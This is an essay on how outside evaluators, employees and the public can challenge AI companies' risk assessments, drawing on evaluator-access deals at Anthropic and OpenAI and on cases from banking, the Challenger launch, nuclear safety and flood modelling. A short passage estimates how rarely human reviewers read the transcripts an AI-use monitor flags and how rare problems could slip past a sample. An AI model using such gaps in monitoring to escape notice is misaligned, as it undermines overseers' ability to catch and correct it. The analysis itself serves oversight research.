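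Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report at this level. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

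Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. It also described an open letter from evaluators who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's rule against financial interests would probably exclude Accenture from reviewing a Risk Report, but that rule was written for report reviewers and may not apply to embedded evaluators.

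OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considered the assessors credible choices but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. By December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had given evaluators some inside access, but Anthropic had given METR more than OpenAI had given anyone. These arrangements are too new to show whether an embedded evaluator can change a release.

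### What critics need besides access

People can use disclosed information to challenge an assessment only if they have the time and skill to understand it, protection from punishment, and someone who has to answer them. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI provide some of these much better than others.

Reviewers most obviously lack time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security executive objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He works for a security company, but the volume of material supports his point. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitor for its programming tool flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts along with summaries written by AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite later figures of 100,000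 cases flagged and 50 transcripts read. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, METR's six people, doing nothing else, could read 1,440 in a 40-hour week, or 1.4% of the 100,000 cases.

They don't need to read every transcript, though. If 1% of the transcripts showed a serious problem, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). One person could read that sample in a little over a week. Six people can check a specific claim well, but they could easily miss a rare problem or one that nobody has thought to look for.

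METR has more of the expertise needed to evaluate a Risk Report than most readers do. Many of the 200 employees who receive the full report will know a lot about AI but little about biological weapons, and a director may know little about either. The company could help them by listing every important assumption, its source, and how confident the experts are in it. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues recommended this practice for keeping risk models up to date.

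It is unclear how well OpenAI staff are protected when they talk to outside evaluators. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. What the employees shared isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who is right, but other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. California's whistleblower rules may not protect them, because the rules don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would protect people better than informal messages do.

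The biggest gap is that executives rarely have to answer criticism of a risk assessment. An engineer who thinks an estimate is too low can object in the internal feedback on a Risk Report, and Anthropic "may" use this feedback to improve the report. Outside reviewers publish their disagreements and can expect help with follow-up questions, but the policy doesn't require executives to reply to their criticisms or explain why they went ahead anyway.

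Critics sometimes succeed without any of these advantages. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers with no special access and no right to an answer read the public text closely and noticed that its research threshold was ambiguous. It could have meant that AI doubled the rate of progress in AI abilities, or only that AI doubled researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

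But that correction was easy for Anthropic to make, and METR's criticism of the staff survey came three months after the launch of Opus 4.6. A company that cares about its reputation will often fix a sentence when a critic is clearly right. Delaying a product is far more expensive, so a duty to answer criticism before launch would make more difference when the criticism calls for a delay.

### Internal audit

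Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should have internal auditors who report directly to the board, a practice common among listed companies, especially in finance. This would give critics inside the company a more direct route to people with power over the executives. Usually, product teams manage the risks of their work, specialists support and challenge them, and auditors check whether the whole system works.

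An auditor could check whether each number in a risk model had a source, whether the team had recorded which experts disagreed, and whether the board had received their objections, all without redoing the biology. Schuett also suggested that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. He acknowledged that auditors would slow the company down, that managers might come to control them, and that their value would depend on their ability to spot weak practices.

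The proposal has had little visible effect, since most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored didn't mention internal audit. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't say that the reviewers are independent of management or report to the board. Embedded evaluators have received far more attention than internal auditors and are more independent, but the company can end their access, and they don't necessarily report to directors who could stop a launch.

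### Secrecy and tiered disclosure

There are good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed risk model of a cyberattack would show criminals which steps AI helps with most, and publishing a biological one could be worse. Companies also have a legitimate interest in hiding how they train their models and how much computing power they use. If they had to publish everything, staff might write less down.

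The 22 experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would get the detailed scenarios and numbers. Participants thought that a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

In the invented ransomware case, the risk model's structure alone wouldn't have revealed that the experts disagreed about the success rate. But the company could keep its own estimate private and publish 5.625%, the success rate at which the release would break the company's limit. An outside expert who believed the true rate was higher could then object, and criminals would learn very little.

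Tiered disclosure addresses concerns about misuse fairly well, because a few vetted reviewers can read a dangerous scenario without making it public. It addresses commercial secrecy less well. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Even METR has no access to model architecture. The public can't check the hidden parts, so it has to trust reviewers the companies have chosen.

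For that reason, the workshop participants wanted to separate those who build risk models from those who check them. Some thought that AI companies should produce the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should test and extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit it. This rule would affect some of the field's experts, such as SaferAI, which scored the framework it had helped G42 write. Jackson and colleagues also suggest further research on randomly assigning evaluators to companies, so that a company couldn't pick a lenient one.

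Companies may also fear being sued if they disclose a danger before they have fixed it. Participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation because airlines were reluctant to share data with their regulator.

The participants expected a trade-off between broad participation and effectiveness. A process open to many people may seem more legitimate, but it makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. They cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works by consensus and has faced pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A small panel of specialists can work faster but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

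The trade-off is probably less severe for some parts of an assessment than for others. Hospital managers, small business owners and patients' groups could tell a company that its risk model ignores cancelled operations, or that it accepts too much harm, without seeing any secret numbers. Only a few people could safely check the estimates for each step of an attack. Months before a launch, a company could therefore consult widely on which harms to count and how much risk to accept. It could leave the dangerous details to a small group of reviewers whose objections it has to answer in writing.

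## How risk numbers changed who was heard in banks and spaceflight

People at banks and NASA have argued over risk numbers for decades, and outsiders have recorded whose views prevailed. This evidence is more direct than any available on AI companies. It includes years of interviews inside banks and sworn testimony about the meeting before a fatal launch.

### Fraser Bank and Goethebank

Anette Mikes, a researcher in accounting and risk management, studied two large banks between January 2001 and September 2005. She conducted 75 interviews with senior staff, watched some of them at work, and gave the banks the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank. She described them in *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009) and again in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011), which adds 53 interviews at five other banks between 2006 and 2010.

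Both banks calculated economic capital, the money a bank needs to survive all but its very worst losses. An earlier paper, *Enterprise risk management in action* (Mikes, 2005), explains that a bank sets this cut-off according to the credit rating it wants. Firms rated AA have historically had a 0.03% chance of defaulting in a year, so a bank that wants an AA rating needs enough capital to survive the year with 99.97% probability. The same measure covers bad loans, trading losses and computer failures, so executives can use it to compare very different departments.

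Risk managers at one bank, Fraser, treated the output of their models as a close picture of the real risk and wanted it to drive decisions, an attitude Mikes calls quantitative enthusiasm. Managers at the other bank, Goethebank, were quantitative sceptics, who took the same kind of output as a sign of trends and a starting point for discussion.

Fraser's approach gave a lot of power to the people who calculated economic capital, because pay there depended primarily on growth in economic profit. In an invented example, a department earns $30 million and needs $200 million of economic capital, for which the bank charges it 10%, or $20 million. Its economic profit is $10 million. If the risk team decides that the department needs $300 million, the charge rises to $30 million and economic profit falls to zero, although the department has made the same loans to the same customers.

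The treasurer and the head of credit lost influence at Fraser. They had judged risks from experience, and the new risk managers called a more quantified approach "more professional". Responsibility for most financial risks moved from the treasurer's department to the risk managers. The head of credit went from making the big lending decisions to managing the loan portfolio, though he kept some part in the largest decisions.

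Other people at Fraser learned to contest the numbers. In the mid-1990s the team that calculated economic capital proposed a method that would have charged the bank's fastest-growing department much more. That department attacked the method and the motives of the team's head for two years, until he and his team left the bank. His successor had a doctorate in physics and had worked in that department. He set up a steering committee that included the most powerful departments and the group risk and finance directors. In November 2002 the committee unanimously approved a method close to the industry average.

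More people therefore took part in Fraser's risk calculation than before, although the members Mikes lists were all senior or came from powerful departments. The new method increased the capital assigned to every department but didn't change any allocation radically, which probably made it easier for them to accept.

At Goethebank, the chief risk officer had only about 30 staff at headquarters, but he set the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. He used it to raise questions he couldn't quantify, such as whether the bank should expand at home or abroad. Risk committees in the bank's insurance business spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics. Managers who knew the business but not the mathematics presented these topics themselves.

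During the European insurance crisis of 2002, Goethebank's economic capital team noticed that the insurance division's investments were getting riskier, but the bank acted only after the division's profits had suffered. The head of the team then proposed using economic capital to monitor performance. The department in charge of performance figures resisted, and his own superiors didn't support him. He withdrew the proposal and left.

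By the end of the study, the Fraser risk managers' numbers influenced pay and budgets throughout the bank, but Mikes found no evidence that the managers regularly influenced major strategic decisions. At Goethebank, she found that risk managers regularly influenced those decisions, although their numbers didn't influence pay and budgets throughout the bank.

### Risk managers who stayed inside the model

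The five other banks split in a similar way, and the split affected who took responsibility when things went wrong. Bank A's chief risk officer told the board how expected losses on each product were changing, but he didn't think it was his job to discuss what would happen if the economy changed completely. After the financial crisis, when his bank had lost a great deal of money, Bank B's director of risk methods likewise said that he had neither made nor suggested any strategic decisions, "because it's not my job".

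Bank E's risk officers had to approve every large loan. One of them turned down an American sugar company whose finances looked excellent, because the business depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. A colleague believed that good risk officers have to be willing to ask naive questions, and that few still were.

These stories make the sceptics look better than they should. A risk officer remembers refusing a loan to a company that later collapsed, but he probably doesn't know what happened to the healthy companies he refused. Mikes also relied mainly on risk staff at these five banks, so the evidence of their influence is mostly their own account. She disclosed that Deutsche Bank helped pay for her earlier fieldwork, although nothing suggests that this affected her findings.

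Bank C doesn't fit the split neatly. Its chief risk officer was enthusiastic about measurement, but during the crisis he asked for a list of his nine largest exposures at nine every morning, before anyone had independently checked the prices. Checked figures would have arrived months late, so he accepted that some of these might be wrong. The rough numbers got him into the board's discussions, and by 2010 people saw him as a likely chief executive. When a decision has a deadline, a timely estimate with known faults may give its author more influence than an excellent one that arrives too late.

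Giving risk managers a say didn't necessarily make a bank safer. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, based on research at fifteen large banks in the year before the crisis, found that more than half of the chief risk officers were often involved in decisions about firm-wide strategy. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, points out that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators tried to limit risk-taking, and that these banks' holdings of complex, untested derivatives then soared. Risk managers may gain influence partly by helping their employer take more risk. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, count the ability to attempt riskier projects among the benefits of good risk management. An AI company's risk model could similarly help its safety team gain influence while the company releases more dangerous AI models.

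### Tools that other people could use

Hall, Mikes and Millo's five-year study of two British banks, *How do risk managers become influential?*, looked at how risk managers got other managers' attention. It distinguishes personal connections from "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and adapting tools that convey the risk managers' expertise to other people.

In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo compare the risk groups at two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. Both groups had the same influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's group worked on important matters throughout the bank, while people outside the specialism of Anglo's group hardly noticed it. Saxon's group was strong in all four skills that separated the two: making tools, finding new problems to work on, working with colleagues, and explaining technical material.

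CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the London School of Economics that followed one risk manager at a British bank for about a decade. She began by collecting information and passing it on in person. Later she distributed 10,000 booklets on her department's view of risk and introduced an early warning system, which executives used in quarterly performance reviews of division heads. Managers who had never asked for her opinion now had to discuss their results in terms she had chosen.

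When a tool works without the expert who built it, executives also have one less reason to include her in their decisions. The researchers concluded that such experts have to stay personally involved in interpreting the results and take part in those decisions. Fraser Bank is an example of what can happen when they don't. Its risk managers had built economic capital into the pay system, so their choices affected every department even when they were absent. But this didn't give them a regular part in strategy, and they weren't in the meetings to explain the limits of their numbers.

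A risk model can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Building a boundary object*, a history of financial risk management, argues that as people came to agree on using risk systems, the accuracy of the systems' predictions mattered less to them. Traders, managers and exchanges each had a use for the numbers and needed everyone else to use the same ones. If an AI company's lawyers, executives and regulators all come to rely on one risk model, an engineer who shows it is inaccurate will be asking all of them to change how they work.

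Risk managers can build tools that don't reduce everything to money. *Toolmaking in Risk Management* describes how risk managers at two Canadian organisations where failures could be disastrous built a "risk appetite radar" to help decision-makers consider several values at once. The managers developed it partly by trial and error, even though people in their field disagreed about what "risk appetite" meant.

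### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On some earlier flights, hot gas had burned the O-rings or leaked past them, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew that cold rubber is slower to close a gap.

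According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida the evening before the launch. The Thiokol staff recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight, after which engineers had found the worst leak so far.

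NASA's officials objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, considered the data inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another official said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the seals, later testified that he was asked during the call to quantify his concern and answered that he couldn't, because he had no data. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they said GPT-4o felt slightly off.

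Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague made their case again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. The senior manager present said this had to be a management decision, and told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers. NASA accepted the new recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

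The top NASA officials who gave final approval had the authority to stop the launch, but they didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected.

Better numbers were available, but the discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used data from before the accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13% (*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, 1989).

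That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F. Even so, it suggests that a risk model could have helped Boisjoly if somebody had built one beforehand. He and his colleagues had only hours to prepare their charts. When managers demand numbers the night before a launch, they mostly exclude people who haven't yet quantified their evidence.

The demand also applied only to the engineers who opposed the launch. Nobody on the call had to produce a calculation showing that the O-rings would work in the cold. Boisjoly felt that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas NASA's reviews normally required contractors to show that it was safe. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out a danger, which put the burden on showing that the model was safe.

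### One failure in 100, or one in 100,000

NASA's managers did estimate the shuttle's overall risk, putting the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the two estimates in an appendix to the Commission's report. At management's rate, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

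The engineers didn't all agree either, as Feynman's figures for a failure of the shuttle's main engines show.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of main engine failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimates get more optimistic from the outside adviser to the manufacturer, and management's is the most optimistic. Four estimates can't prove that interests caused the differences, but they are a reason to ask who each expert works for before averaging their estimates.

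NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Management's figure was almost certainly wrong, and putting a number on the risk hadn't by itself protected anyone. The figure may have done harm, because an official who believed it had little reason to worry about an engineer's vague unease.

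### Did managers override the engineers?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. In this account, the engineers knew about the danger and managers overrode them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found a burned O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any burning, but they analysed the damage, decided the safety margin was large enough, and approved the next flight. When that flight returned safely, they took this as evidence for their analysis. Over several years, engineers and managers came to accept as normal a fault that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

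She argues that the managers on the call mostly followed NASA's rules. Those rules favoured quantitative evidence, and by that standard Boisjoly's case was weak. Thiokol was also asking for a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after its own engineers' analyses had supported flying for years.

Vaughan's account explains why so many competent people found the demand for numbers reasonable. It explains the private half-hour less well, since four managers had heard their engineers' advice and chose not to ask for it again. Both accounts can be right about different parts of what happened, but they suggest different remedies. A veto for engineers would have saved the crew if managers simply overrode them. But if Vaughan is right, the engineers probably wouldn't have used a veto during the years when they too considered the damage acceptable. A written limit on O-ring damage, fixed before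 the first flight, might have helped more, because each exception would have required someone to argue openly for changing the limit.

### NASA's risk assessments after Challenger

NASA had long avoided this kind of calculation. Its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* reports that an early estimate for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged NASA from making more until after Challenger. NASA relied mostly on long lists of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. These lists showed managers what could go wrong but not how likely it was.

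After the accident, a committee of the US National Research Council urged NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear power amid fierce public disputes. The method combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of losing the vehicle. In 1995, NASA's contractor SAIC put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 131 per flight, which gave NASA an official figure that supported the working engineers, who had given Feynman a similar estimate.

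An estimate of damage to the space shuttle Columbia had little influence on managers during its January 2003 mission. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and a computer program engineers used suggested that the foam could have broken through the heat-resistant tiles. Analysts discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage and the foam was hundreds of times larger than the objects used to test the program. Managers also turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. The accident investigators found that engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They recommended that an independent technical authority, with its own funding, control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

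NASA later set formal limits on estimated risk. It required companies carrying astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the risk of losing a crew to at most 1 in 270 per mission. In 2020, NASA estimated the risk for SpaceX's Crew Dragon at 1 in 276. SpaceX could design to a known target, but the margin was so narrow that whoever settled a disputed input could have decided whether the spacecraft passed.

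### How far AI companies resemble them

Banks have records of millions of loans, so a risk manager who doubts an estimate can often check it within a few years. NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident, but engineers had recovered and inspected boosters from nearly all of them. AI companies have no such record for the catastrophes they worry about most, so critics will find it harder to prove the companies' estimates wrong.

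AI models also change faster. The shuttle kept the same basic design for thirty years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled its successor and released another version within eleven weeks. A risk model built for one release may be out of date by the next. This favours people who can produce a rough estimate quickly, like Bank C's chief risk officer, and makes it harder for outsiders to check an estimate while it is still current.

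International rules required banks to measure several kinds of risk and hold capital against them. That gave risk managers a reason to take part in discussions even when nobody wanted to listen to them. AI companies face no comparable requirement to hold back a model because of a calculated risk, so a safety team's risk estimate affects a release only as far as executives or the company's own rules allow. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a risk estimate can change who has real authority without changing who has the right to decide.

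AI evaluators most closely resemble the engineers and bank risk teams in their lack of professional independence. Thiokol's engineers worked for managers who wanted to keep a customer, and Fraser's first economic capital team lost to a department that earned the bank a large profit. Neither group had a professional body strong enough to protect people who gave unwelcome advice, and AI evaluators don't have one yet. Evaluators can often find work elsewhere, which makes it easier to resign, but resigning would not have given Boisjoly what he needed on the evening before the Challenger launch, which was for somebody to listen to him.

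## What public policy research says about expertise and participation

The engineers and risk managers at NASA and the banks argued with colleagues, bosses or clients. Public policy research focuses more on people who have to live with a risk that somebody else calculates, such as farmers and residents. Nearly everyone a frontier model could harm is in that position.

### Three reasons for participation

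Daniel Fiorino, a political scientist who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out the main arguments for public participation in *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990). The normative argument is that people have a right to influence decisions that put them in danger, even if their involvement doesn't improve those decisions. The substantive argument is that participation improves decisions because the public notices things that experts miss. The instrumental argument is that people accept a decision more readily if they took part in it.

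A company would act differently depending on which argument for participation it believed. If it wanted better estimates of ransomware damage, it could invite a dozen people who have restored hospital computers after an attack and ignore everyone else. If it thought people had a right to be heard, it would also have to listen to patients who know nothing about computers. If it only wanted people to accept its decision, it might consult them after deciding to release the model.

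The last approach may not even achieve its aim. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, the sociologist Wynne (2006) described the "intrinsic futility" of using public engagement to create trust when the real purpose is to control how people respond.

Technical difficulty hasn't kept the public out of other decisions, so the public's limited role in AI releases is unusual. Laird (1993) observed that public participation, official or unofficial, had become normal in disputes over where to build nuclear plants, what levels of toxic chemicals to allow in the air, and where to put hazardous waste.

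### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials use numbers mostly because other people distrust their judgement, and less because numbers worked so well in the natural sciences. An unelected official can defend a decision more easily by showing that anyone applying the same rule would have reached it.

Porter's best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. The engineers' first calculations were makeshift. In his IAI essay *Trust in Numbers*, which shares its title with his book, Porter explains that opponents could now hold the engineers to this standard in public hearings and in court, which soon forced the engineers to formalise their methods.

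Experts whom people already trust tend to resist such rules. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of nineteenth-century British actuaries, who told a parliamentary committee that a sound insurance company "depends on judgment and discretion". One of them feared that the government would appoint a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of insurance. The actuaries had a point, since a bad rule makes every company make the same mistake, but they were also defending their own freedom to decide.

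A numerical rule limits what insiders can do, but outsiders need new skills to use it. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year indefinitely. Whether the benefits exceed the cost depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. At 4%, the benefits are worth $500,000 / 0.04 = $12.5 million today and the dam passes, but at 6% they are worth about $8.3 million and it fails. A railway company that opposes the dam can hire an economist to argue for 6%. A farmer whose land the reservoir would cover probably can't, and the rule may give no weight to his attachment to the land.

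Porter's argument suggests that better modelling alone won't persuade AI companies to let a risk estimate bind them. They are more likely to accept a binding estimate when a regulator, court or insurer distrusts their judgement and has enough power to demand one. Many people already distrust the companies, but few have that power.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there in June, at first for only three weeks, because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. It didn't, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

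In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne used interviews with the farmers to study why they came to distrust the scientists. The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass could still absorb the caesium, so the sheep kept eating it.

The scientists also ignored practical advice. They fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming the open hills would do badly in a pen, so the results would reveal little about normal conditions. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

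Many farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had caught fire in 1957. Officials had assured them that Chernobyl was responsible. According to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice partly by their experience of the institution that gives it and by whether it respects their way of life. A sceptical review, Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, accepted that the official advice was confused but questioned Wynne's interpretation that both sides were defending their social identities. The facts about soil and sheep support the substantive argument for participation whether or not that interpretation is right. But Wynne studied a case in which the experts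 turned out to be wrong, so the case can't show how often local people know more than experts.

### Who counts as an expert

Wynne's study became a standard argument for involving "lay experts". Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, thought sociologists had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In their view, sociologists had shown that people without formal qualifications can be experts, but had set no limit on who counts as one. Anyone could then claim an equal say on any technical question.

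Collins and Evans propose expertise itself as the limit on participation, whether or not a person has a qualification. On their reading, the Cumbrian farmers were experts on hill sheep without certificates. They had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, meaning enough skill to add to the knowledge of a field. The government scientists lacked interactional expertise, which is enough understanding of someone else's field to hold a useful conversation about it. The two sides can combine what they know if either has it. If neither does, a go-between can help, and Collins and Evans suggest that a Greenpeace scientist might have put the farmers' case in terms the officials would accept.

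Under this rule, a hospital technician who has dealt with three ransomware attacks could help estimate the damage from a fourth. A famous AI researcher would have no special authority on how viruses spread, because Collins and Evans treat scientists outside their own field as ordinary citizens. Citizens keep their political rights to influence what society does, but those rights don't entitle them to settle technical questions.

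Collins and Evans also write that the scientists closest to a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing counter-arguments, while people one step away, who rely on simplified accounts, become certain sooner. This is a reason to be careful with summaries, since an executive who reads one page about a risk estimate may believe it more firmly than the people who produced it.

Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans, among others, had misread him. He asked whether these disputes are about who has knowledge or about what concerns people and what the issue means to them. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, similarly argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that the public should take part to challenge how experts frame a question, as well as to add information.

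Collins and Evans accept that the public has political rights, and Wynne doesn't claim that everyone understands the science of caesium. They mainly disagree about whether technical questions can be separated from political ones before the public gets involved. In the invented ransomware case, specialists should estimate whether 4.5% or 6% of attacks succeed, but they have no special right to decide that a cancelled operation matters only for what it costs the hospital. However, the people who build a risk model normally make both decisions. Collins and Evans' rule therefore works well for estimating a model's inputs but badly for deciding what the model should measure.

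### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team of about 60 people. They drew event trees, which trace what could follow a failure such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed safety system to the broken valves and human mistakes that could cause it. They multiplied the chances of the steps along each path, as SaferAI did much later for cyberattacks, and then added up the results for all the paths.

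The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 200 years on average. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range of one every 40 to 1,000 years.

Most people encountered the study through its executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. The summary's main charts of deaths covered those soon after an accident but left out cancer deaths years later. To object to the comparison, readers needed to know how the team had made it, but they didn't need to understand fault trees.

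After criticism from outside scientists and pressure from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a seven-member review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including Frank von Hippel, a prominent critic of the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and said regulators should use it more. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found the calculations so hard to follow that other experts could not review them properly, and judged the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

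Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk. Its fault trees were therefore more useful as a warning than its overall risk estimate.

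The study did give critics something specific to attack, and the Lewis group succeeded because it had access, expertise and members who disagreed with each other. But the group reported almost three years after the study came out, and by then the public had already heard the meteorite comparison.

### Residents who helped to build a flood model

In all these disputes, outsiders were responding to analysis that experts had already done. *Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in the Ryedale district of North Yorkshire that involved residents before there was a model. Scientists and residents worked together on flooding around the town of Pickering.

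The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had proposed flood walls in 2001 but withdrew the plan after local objections. Its consultants then compared eight options, including a large dam upstream, but no further work followed. Flood defences in England must pass a cost–benefit test much like the one Porter describes, so the town's chances of getting them depended on what the consultants' models could represent.

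The university team advertised in newspapers and shop windows for five local people and recruited eight. According to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008), the group held six main meetings between September 2007 and July 2008. Residents brought photographs and flood-damaged carpet, corrected the Agency's flood maps from memory, and marked places where something might hold water back.

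*Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes how residents' ideas changed a flood model. The scientists had arrived with a sophisticated program for studying how land use affects floods, but it could not represent the small dams the group wanted to try. One of the scientists had written a simple teaching tool, which he developed into the group's main model. At the third meeting, residents used laptops to place small earth dams, called bunds, along the streams and see how much each one reduced the flood.

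A bund lets the normal flow through and stores the excess. Suppose a town floods when its river carries more than 20 cubic metres a second, and a storm raises the flow to 24 for three hours. The excess is 4 × 3 × 3,600 = 43,200 cubic metres, so ten bunds that each store 4,320 could prevent the flood if they all fill at the right time. A bund on a stream that carries little water would hardly help. Earlier studies had modelled only a large structure on a tributary that contributed little to the flooding in Pickering. Residents knew which stream mattered, and which farmers might accept a flooded field for two or three days.

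Residents also contributed data. One photographed vegetation in the rivers, and the group used the pictures to estimate how much the plants slowed the water. The group then ran these estimates through a standard American model, and the results suggested that plants and sediment could be adding quite significantly to local floods.

Residents and scientists questioned the results together, asking what would happen if a bund burst or if delaying one river's peak made it coincide with another's. Most of the group concluded that upstream storage might reduce flooding at fairly low cost.

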